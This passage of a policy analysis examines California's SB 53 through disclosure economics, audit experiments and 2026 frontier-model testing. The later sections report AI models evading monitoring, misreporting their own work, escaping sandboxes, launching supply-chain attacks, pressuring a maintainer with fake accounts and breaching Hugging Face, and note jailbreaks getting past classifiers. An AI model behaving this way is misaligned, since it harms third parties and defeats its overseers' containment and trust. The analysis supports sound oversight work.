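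Defenders of SB 53 also argue that disclosure is a sensible first step. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, notes that the field still lacks agreed standards on dangerous behavior, and that the law's reporting is meant to give policymakers the information they need to write better rules. Brookings makes a similar case but wonders whether transparency reports will "drift toward boilerplate". That risk seems high for disclosures about outside evaluators, and boilerplate would do little to help legislators design an audit requirement.

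## What economic theory and studies of other industries say about disclosure and audits

Supporters of SB 53 expect publication to change how developers behave, because careful developers will want to prove they are careful and careless ones will lose business or attract regulators. Economists have long studied this idea, mostly in markets for ordinary goods. Their theory describes when people can rely on companies to reveal bad news about themselves. Field studies of restaurants and factories show what happened when governments made information public or changed who paid the auditors.

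### Why silence can look like bad news

If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, both sell at the same price, and sellers of bad products have reason to keep quiet. Economists call this the lemons problem. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that voluntary disclosure can solve the problem if sellers can prove their claims.

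In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or make a vague statement, but may not lie. A buyer who hears that a box holds at least six apples should assume that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller reveals the true number. Economists call this process "unraveling."

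The same reasoning could apply to AI developers. Suppose their safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own score, can prove it for free, and wants to look as safe as possible. If a developer doesn't disclose its score, the audience assumes it has the average score of all the developers that don't disclose.

| Round | Scores of silent developers | Score the audience gives them | Who gains by publishing |
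|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Those above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | Those above 25 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | Those above 12.5 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | Those above 6.25 |

The silent group halves each round, so after seven rounds only developers that score below 0.8 are still silent. The buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models don't need the rounds, because they can work out the result in advance and assume the worst of anyone who withholds information.

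If people reacted to AI developers this way, the gaps in SB 53 would hardly matter. In the earlier hypothetical example, Cedar would voluntarily publish that its evaluator had six weeks, and readers would conclude that Birch, which allowed only four days, had something to hide.

Grossman drew a similar conclusion about law in general. If disclosure costs nothing, a duty to disclose adds no benefit beyond a ban on lying. A broad duty might even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits will publish so much that buyers can't find the important facts. But he urged "extreme caution" about this conclusion, since his result does not hold when disclosure is costly.

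### Whether frontier developers meet the conditions

The argument depends on claims that people can check. SB 53's ban on misleading statements comes close to meeting the assumption that sellers can't lie. But Grossman's buyers can also check a claim for free by opening the box and counting the apples, while a customer who pays for access to an AI model can't count the days an outside evaluator spent on it. Vague claims are even harder to check. Grossman mentions a doctor who claims to be the world's best ulcer doctor, which is hard to verify because "best" is not specific enough. A developer's claim that experts "thoroughly tested" its model has the same problem.

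Grossman's solution for qualities that sellers can't prove is a warranty. A carmaker may be unable to show that its cars are well built, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, and buyers will suspect any carmaker that offers less than full cover. Warranties would work badly for catastrophic risk, because the damage from a disaster that a developer's model contributed to might exceed everything the company owns, and most of the victims might never have been its customers.

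Developers must also be able to prove their scores without losing much in the process. In the example above, suppose a developer loses the equivalent of 10 points by getting a credible outside assessment, through fees, a delayed release or the exposure of trade secrets. A developer that scores 15 would net 5 points if it got the assessment. If it stays silent, the audience gives it 10, the average for developers below 20. All developers below 20 therefore stay silent, and if the loss were 50 points, nobody would publish.

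The audience must also know that the developer has something to reveal. Later economists dropped this assumption and found that unraveling can stop early. Suppose half of the developers have never tested their models properly, so they have no score to publish. A silent developer might now simply not know its score, so a developer with a bad result can hide among the untested ones. With the same even spread of scores, developers that know their score will stay silent if it is below about 41, which is also the average for the whole silent group.

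SB 53 partly addresses this problem, because a large developer can't lawfully pretend that an outside test never happened. But a developer that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to commission the test and truthfully report that it used no outside evaluators.

Milgrom also considered buyers with limited attention. If a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller reports the most favorable ones. For example, if a developer has ten test results and readers have time for three, it reports its top scores of 92, 90 and 88. A sensible reader knows that the other seven are no higher than 88, but can't tell whether they are 85 or 5. A long system card could have this effect even if every sentence in it is true.

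In Grossman's and Milgrom's theories, buyers also agree about which products are better. No comparable ranking exists for the safety of frontier AI models. If one developer reports a multiple-choice test about biological weapons and another reports a trial with human volunteers, few readers could tell which company has the safer model.

The most serious difference is probably who bears the risk. A buyer of apples wants more apples, but a business that pays for an AI model to write software gets the same software whether or not the model could also help somebody build a weapon, and the danger falls mostly on other people. Some customers, investors and employees will care anyway, and governments certainly should, but self-interest gives AI customers much less reason than apple buyers to punish silence.

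Unraveling is incomplete even in markets that better meet these conditions. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona began giving restaurants hygiene grades that they could choose whether to disclose. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a grade appearing online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose, as the theory predicts. But among restaurants with an A, the cleanest were less likely to disclose than those that had only just earned the grade. The researchers think the best restaurants withheld their grades to show that they didn't need to advertise their hygiene. Diners who avoided every restaurant that didn't disclose would therefore have missed some of the cleanest in the county.

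### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence for compulsory disclosure also comes from restaurants. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants post a hygiene grade for customers to see, and the rule took effect in January 1998. County inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but the scores had not been displayed. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

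Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* used inspection records and confidential sales-tax data to follow 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Cities within the county began requiring restaurants to display their grade cards at different times. Until a city did so, its restaurants received cards but could choose whether to display them, which let the researchers compare compulsory with voluntary disclosure. They also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California.

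| Estimated effect | Compulsory display | Voluntary display |
|---|---|---|
| Hygiene scores | Up 5.3 percent | Up 3.9 percent |
| Revenue of restaurants with an A | Up 5.7 percent | Up 3.3 percent |
| Hospital admissions for foodborne illness (since disputed) | Down 20 percent | Down 13 percent |

Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display their grades, an A was worth nearly $15,000 to a restaurant with average sales of $260,000 a year. Revenue rose only about 0.7 percent for restaurants with a B and fell about 1 percent for those with a C. Restaurants therefore had a good financial reason to improve their hygiene.

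Jin and Leslie warn against reading the fairly similar results for voluntary display as support for the unraveling argument, because restaurants may have prepared early for a rule that they expected to become compulsory. Diners also don't seem to have treated a missing card as bad news. News reports had emphasized that display was compulsory, so people may have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. Customers could not distinguish a restaurant with no grade from one hiding a bad grade, which is the same problem as with the untested developers.

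The cards also seem to have changed the inspectors' behavior. After the county introduced the cards, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors were probably overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. The inspectors worked for the county, which made random follow-up visits to guard against bribery and manipulation. If they became more lenient out of sympathy, an auditor who hopes the company will hire them again next year has a stronger motive to do the same.

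The inspectors' role limits how far this study applies to SB 53. Public officials visited the kitchens and graded every restaurant on the same scale, and restaurants displayed those grades rather than writing their own hygiene reports. The Los Angeles results are therefore evidence for publishing the findings of an outside check, which is closer to an audit with a public report than to SB 53.

### The dispute over food poisoning

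Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the 20 percent fall in hospital admissions in 61 percent of the adoption debates it identified. But when the researchers collected more data, they concluded that the finding of a 20 percent fall was wrong.

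Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, a year after hospital admissions peaked in Southern California's salmonella outbreak, the largest in the state's history. Admissions were therefore already falling in Los Angeles when the grades arrived, while northern California had not had the outbreak. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading rules, and found almost the same apparent effect. When they corrected the statistical model and added campylobacter, another leading cause of food poisoning, the effect of the grades disappeared.

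In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They still found a pronounced fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, argued that the benefits of grading were unlikely to have spread from Los Angeles across Southern California. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York City. If the benefits had spread, hospital admissions should have fallen first in Los Angeles and later elsewhere, but they fell everywhere at once. The salmonella outbreak is a simpler explanation. Its main source appears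 to have been one large egg ranch, and the state responded with salmonella testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules for eggs.

The critics are more convincing about illness, but they did not re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and revenue. It remains plausible that diners noticed the grades and restaurants responded.

A study of New York City offers some evidence that restaurant grades reduce illness. Between 2011 and 2015, after the city introduced letter grades, its rate of salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state, compared with the previous five years, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). But the city did not assign grades at random, so something else may have caused the difference, as apparently happened in Los Angeles.

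### The general case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". They argue that disclosure laws require too much of everyone involved. Legislators must choose the right information, companies must present it clearly, and ordinary people must find it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise to do this. Legislators still favor disclosure because it costs the government little and seems to leave people free to choose.

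SB 53 fits much of this description. Few chatbot users will read the developer's framework, and fewer could judge whether its thresholds are sensible. The law was also easier to pass than an audit requirement.

One reply to the skeptics is that disclosure works if it is simple and reaches people when they are making a decision. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil call this "targeted transparency", and their leading example was the Los Angeles restaurant grade card. Ho and colleagues have weakened that example, although the revenue figures still suggest that people will use a grade posted in a window. The reply does little to support SB 53, because a framework is long and technical and nobody sees one when choosing a model.

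A better defense of disclosure is that it requires only a few expert readers, so ordinary customers don't have to read the documents. A watchdog group can compare a company's framework with its system card and complain publicly, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI, and journalists, insurers and legislators can use what it finds. But the documents must have enough detail for readers to catch a company breaking its promises, and SB 53 does not guarantee that much detail about outside evaluators.

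Other disclosure rules have had mixed results. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that public report cards for nursing homes had only a "minimal" effect, and that school grades affected house prices at first but less over time. Report cards for heart surgery seem to have done harm, because they gave hospitals a reason to avoid the sickest patients. A developer could respond similarly to public test results, by choosing tests its model is likely to pass.

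### Self-reported figures and "comply or explain"

The US Toxics Release Inventory resembles SB 53 more than restaurant grades do, because companies supply the information themselves. Since the late 1980s, industrial facilities have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the federal government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell considerably in the early years, and supporters of disclosure often cite the decline as a success.

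A facility can often estimate its releases instead of measuring them. If a factory reports 100 tons one year and 70 the next, it may have installed better equipment or changed its estimation method, and neighbors reading the inventory can't tell which. Someone has to compare the reports with independent measurements, and a disclosure law does not by itself pay anyone to do that.

The inventory still has an advantage over SB 53's rule on outside evaluators because it requires factories to report numbers. Residents can compare two factories, or the same factory in two years, and an expert can challenge a figure that looks too low. The SB 53 rule requires developers to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved," but not a figure that people could compare or challenge in the same way.

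The "comply or explain" approach to corporate governance, best known from Britain, is another close parallel. A code recommends practices to companies listed on a stock exchange, such as having enough independent directors. A company may depart from the code if it explains why. Shareholders can then accept the explanation, sell their shares or vote against the directors.

SB 53's duty to describe the use of third parties is weaker in two ways. California recommends no level of outside testing, so a developer that used no evaluators has not departed from any norm. The developer also doesn't have to give a reason, so readers don't learn whether it couldn't find anyone qualified, thought the model was harmless, or wanted to release it sooner.

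A recommended practice would give readers part of the shared scale that the unraveling argument depends on. If California recommended that evaluators get the 20 business days in the EU's code, Birch would have to explain why its evaluator had only four. Birch might write that four days were "appropriate to the model's risk profile", which would tell readers almost nothing. Shareholders can respond to such an answer by voting on the company's board, an option the public doesn't have with an AI developer.

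### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Audits, which are supposed to prevent companies from misreporting their own conduct, can also fail. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence. Unlike the working group's historical cases, the study was a randomized experiment, so the researchers could compare two audit systems directly.

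In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and the state could disqualify those who filed inaccurate reports. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

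In practice, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Auditors could expect more business if they were known to be lenient, and could charge less if they didn't collect samples.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

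- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these "backchecks". The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

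Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower readings were more likely to attract attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest people, which suggests that the main problem was how plants hired and paid auditors.

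Plants under the new system also polluted less. When the researchers measured emissions independently about six months after the last audits, these plants' emissions were lower by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another: without backchecks, a plant could have bribed its state-assigned auditor; without random assignment, a lenient auditor would still have attracted clients; and without adequate pay, an auditor could not have afforded to take the samples. They also found some evidence, though not from the randomized comparison, that the accuracy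 bonus alone improved reporting.

The Gujarat study cautions that its results may not apply to other industries or countries. Still, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat is standard for private audits around the world, and both of California's abandoned audit clauses would have used it. Both clauses would have fined dishonest auditors, but Gujarat's penalties for inaccurate reports did not stop auditors from filing them.

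SB 1047 came closer to addressing the problem than the July 2025 version of SB 53, because the state could perhaps have used its rules for auditors to limit how developers chose or paid them. (Illinois has since written its own rules on who may audit.)

In Gujarat, the same kind of audit, with many of the same auditors, worked much better once the incentives changed. A legislature that wants reliable audits has to decide who selects the auditor, where the money comes from, and who checks the auditor's work.

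### What carries over to frontier AI

Gujarat's regulator oversaw about 20,000 plants, while only twelve companies had published frontier AI frameworks by May 2025. Having so few companies makes some of the Gujarat reforms easier. California could assign an auditor to each large developer, pay for the audits through a fee on the developers, and recheck part of every audit, where Gujarat rechecked one reading in five. Having so few companies would also make some problems worse. An auditor with only two or three possible clients could lose much of its income by offending one, and the few people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them may have worked for these companies or hope to.

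A small number of companies also makes it hard to learn whether a policy works. Duflo and colleagues could compare 233 plants under the new rules with 240 under the old ones. With only six AI developers in each group, one unusual company could determine the result.

This is even harder when the harms are rare. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader point out that a few outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospital admissions for food poisoning, so a sound study can miss even a large effect. Catastrophes caused by AI should be far rarer than food poisoning. Suppose the chance of one is 2 percent a year, and a new law halves it to 1 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 82 percent without the law and 90 percent with it. Legislators would therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe about whether the law had helped.

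Backchecks also depend on agreement about how to measure. In Gujarat, two technicians used the same equipment and standard procedures at the same place, so a large difference between their readings suggested that one of them was wrong. But two competent, honest evaluators could disagree about whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon because they used different prompts or gave the model different tools. Paying evaluators according to how closely their results matched a second evaluator's might lead them all to use the same flawed test.

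This problem is much smaller for compliance audits. A second auditor can use dates, contracts and records to check whether a developer ran a promised test before release, how many days an outside evaluator had, and whether the evaluator received the documents the developer had promised. These checks don't require a settled science of AI risk, and they are the ones that matter most for SB 53's disclosures about outside evaluators.

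The plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could act on what it learned. It could order a plant to close or have its electricity disconnected, and it issued thousands of warnings and penalties. The penalties in SB 53 are much weaker. More accurate reports would still help California's Attorney General find violations and help legislators see how often they occur. The state could begin by checking a random sample of developers' statements about outside testing against the underlying contracts and records, and publishing the share found to be false.

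## What developers have published and how the law has been enforced

In the eleven months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic each released several frontier models, and their system cards described some outside testing. The law does not require developers to say how long evaluators had or whether they could test a model without its safeguards, but some evaluators have published these details themselves. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents.

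### Outside testing in recent system cards

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November 2026. The company judged that the model met its framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI also judged that the model met the lower "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities and for helping to improve AI itself.

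The card includes some unflattering results. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, was better at evading monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A company publishing only its best results would have omitted these, although readers still can't tell what OpenAI left out.

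Outsiders contributed to several parts of the card. One section covers the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) findings on the model's alignment, or whether it behaves as its developer intends. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's description of a test by Sequitur Research of how much laboratory work the model could do alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulation and design a way to check its initial findings.

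The contents list of OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, roughly shows how much space the card gave to outsiders' work. The chapter on monitorability, which covers how well people can oversee the model by reading its reasoning, begins on page 43, and the next chapter begins on page 71. UK AISI's part of the monitorability chapter begins on page 70. A section on alignment testing by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, begins and ends on page 43. A short section may summarize months of work, but a reader who relied on the card alone would learn much more about OpenAI's tests than about anyone else's.

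Anthropic's cards also report outside testing. In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research, and wrote that testing by the evaluation organization METR was "consistent with this conclusion". Anthropic also judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". METR's testing on AI research doesn't help a reader assess the weapons judgment.

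In the card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. The company rated the incident low severity and said it was reporting it for transparency. It did not name the partner in that passage.

Anthropic released the current versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. The system card includes a METR report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

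### What evaluators have published themselves

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of an outside test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gained access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November, delivered its final report on 13 November, and published a summary on 2 December, about two weeks after the model's release.

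SecureBio tested several versions of the same model. One had all the safeguards that the public version would have. Another lacked the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests about biology, and a third had no biological safeguards. This let SecureBio distinguish what the model could do from what OpenAI's safeguards would let an ordinary user do.

The most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with the classifiers off, refused only 2.1 percent of requests for help in evading DNA screening, the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Earlier OpenAI models, also tested with the classifiers off, had refused every such request. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a new version that refused all of them.

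Ordinary users would probably not have got this help even without the fix, because every version with the full safeguards refused the requests throughout the assessment. But a jailbreak can get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers. In those cases, the remaining protection is the model's own refusals, which outside testing improved before release.

SecureBio had 15 weekdays between first access and its final report, while the EU's code of practice recommends 20 business days. It had only a week with the updated versions. It still found a serious weakness within four days, so a short test can be useful, but no one can say whether it would have found more in another week.

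This disclosure is much closer to what the July 2025 print of SB 53 would have required than to what the enacted law requires. It includes the dates, the evaluator's access and the main findings. SecureBio states that it kept control of its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. SecureBio's full report compares the assessment with an AI Evaluator Forum standard for transparent, independent testing. Such standards can replace some of the missing disclosures, but only when the evaluator adopts one and is free to publish.

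UK AISI has also published results from its own testing of GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. It asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity test, and checked whether it would attack targets that were off limits. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked such targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that other people will later install. The institute simulated every action and turned off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks.

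GPT-6 Astra launched supply-chain attacks in 29.2 percent of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, according to Constantin (2026). It created fake identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects. The institute published its account on 28 September, 25 days after the date on OpenAI's system card.

On 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It describes a test of the models' hacking ability on a simulated corporate network, whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. Both models completed the test with their cyber safeguards off. The institute calls the test its hardest of this kind to date.

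| Model | Outside evaluator | Main result | Where the result appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | An early version rarely refused to help evade DNA screening; OpenAI then fixed this | SecureBio's own report |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | The model broke into a network with no planted weakness | UK AISI's own paper |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | The model attacked off-limits targets in 29.2 percent of simulations | UK AISI's own report |
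| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Unnamed partner | The model read files outside its sandbox | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Mythos 5 | METR | Testing agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research | Anthropic's system card |

When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and added that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. OpenAI thus held the same kind of veto that the invented company Birch held over its evaluator. Readers may never learn of such a veto unless the evaluator mentions it.

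### Safeguards and models that outsiders could not fully test

A system card can truthfully state that an expert body tested a model's safeguards even if the developer changed them afterward, as happened with GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem at issue and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer objected that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word for this.

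That objection is slightly too strong, because people outside OpenAI apparently took part in those campaigns. But OpenAI organized the campaigns and reported the results, while the institute, which had no product to sell, could not complete its own check. A developer that read the word "extent" in SB 53 narrowly could mention both groups of testers without explaining this difference.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that several independent organizations also could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, after its release. The model refused some of their questions and passed others to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one set of tests, ProgramBench, it fell back to the older model every time.

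These restrictions may well prevent misuse, but they also limit what an outsider with an ordinary account can learn. The outsider can test the safeguards but learns little about what the underlying model could do if those safeguards failed. A legal safe harbor would not solve this, because it would remove the threat of a lawsuit but leave the restrictions in place. The researcher would need the kind of access that SecureBio had, and the developer decides who gets it.

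### Whether SB 53 changed what developers publish

Nobody can yet tell how much of this disclosure is due to SB 53. In 2025, months before the law took effect, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 that drew on METR's assessment. The companies might have published similar cards in 2026 without a legal duty to do so.

SecureBio's account was fuller than METR's GPT-5 report of a year earlier, which OpenAI had to approve, but the difference is weak evidence that the law improved reporting. METR's other reports had not needed approval, so the GPT-5 report was unusual even in 2025. SecureBio also had a professional standard to follow, and OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which calls for more outside evaluation than California does. The models had also become more dangerous, which gave OpenAI its own reasons to want an outside assessment.

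SB 53 has no good comparison group because it took effect for every large frontier developer on the same day. Companies below the revenue threshold differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in too many other ways to show what those two would have done without the law.

SB 53 may still have had an effect that doesn't appear in a comparison like this. A company that publishes a system card voluntarily can stop when the results become embarrassing or a competitor stops first. Anthropic gave this as a reason for supporting the bill. The law would matter most in a year when a developer wanted to publish less, and the 2026 cards can't show whether any developer would have done so without it.

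### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says the attack did no harm.

The institute published an incident report and, in October, a follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. This did not make it attack less often, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often remarked that they were being tested, which may partly explain their better behavior. Anthropic published its own assessment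 the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The model misbehaved, but the institute also failed to contain it. The institute had disabled the safeguards and left the model connected to the internet. It ran its later test of GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, so the model could not reach a real target. Other organizations have had similar accidents, and by late September UK AISI could cite reports of unauthorized attacks involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

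SB 53 probably did not require anyone to make the Mythos 5 finding public. Anthropic had published the model's system card in June, and an evaluator's discovery a month later does not trigger a new transparency report.

The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. This incident does not seem to qualify, because Mythos 5 injured nobody and deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer. Three of the four categories in the law's definition require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

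Even if Anthropic had filed a report, the public would not have seen it, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The public learned about the attack because a foreign government institute chose to publish an embarrassing account of its own test. A private evaluator under contract to Anthropic might not have done the same.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The disputed safeguards were meant to prevent the model itself from misbehaving, such as by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

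OpenAI based its defense on the phrase "in conjunction with," according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI included this interpretation in the model's safety report and said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

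Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. The Midas Project's complaint is stronger because a developer that changes its framework has to publish a justification, but one that only explains the old wording in a system card can say that nothing has changed.

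The two sides also disagreed about the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks on its own. Under OpenAI's reading of the framework, whether the company broke the law depends on this uncertain measurement. A compliance auditor would have needed a capability evaluation to settle the matter.

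The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". That low standard may also be the state's main difficulty, because OpenAI wrote the rule it may have broken and now interprets it in the way most favorable to itself. The complaint doesn't show that outsiders who find a possible violation can get a ruling on it.

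### The Hugging Face incident and the state's lawsuit

A more serious incident followed in July, when an OpenAI agent exploited a software vulnerability to escape from a testing environment, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that the environment was in fact "secure and isolated". The letter cites a Reuters report in which sources said that OpenAI did not notice for a week.

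Fifteen states joined the demand for answers. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office says the model allegedly gained unauthorized access to several computer networks before the days-long breach at Hugging Face.

California acted over the next three months:

- **August 2026:** Bonta announced a formal investigation into the incident.
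- **29 September:** His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.
- **30 September:** Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reported the Attorney General's statement that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.
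- **15 November:** Bonta sued OpenAI.

California accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect people.

A false claim that OpenAI had isolated its test systems could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, unless the good-faith exception applied. California's general consumer protection laws also prohibit misleading the public. But SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for testing environments, so to show that weak containment itself violated SB 53, the state would have to find a promise in OpenAI's framework that the company broke.

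The incident also shows a gap in what the public can learn about models before release. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report because the agent was still in testing, and the public cannot see the summaries of internal risks that developers send to Cal OES. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the risk of an escape, or whether anyone at Cal OES read them.

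The state responded much more visibly to the Hugging Face incident than to the Midas Project's complaint, possibly because the incident had a victim and a clear sequence of events, while the complaint was about the meaning of a phrase. The office may also have investigated the complaint privately. The public record so far suggests that a developer has more to fear from an accident that makes the news than from a discrepancy between its framework and its system card. An audit would be most useful for finding such discrepancies before they lead to an accident.

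Officials can subpoena a company's internal records and compare them with its public statements, which is some of what an auditor would do. But they do this after they suspect a problem, and the subpoena covers the company under investigation, not its competitors.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

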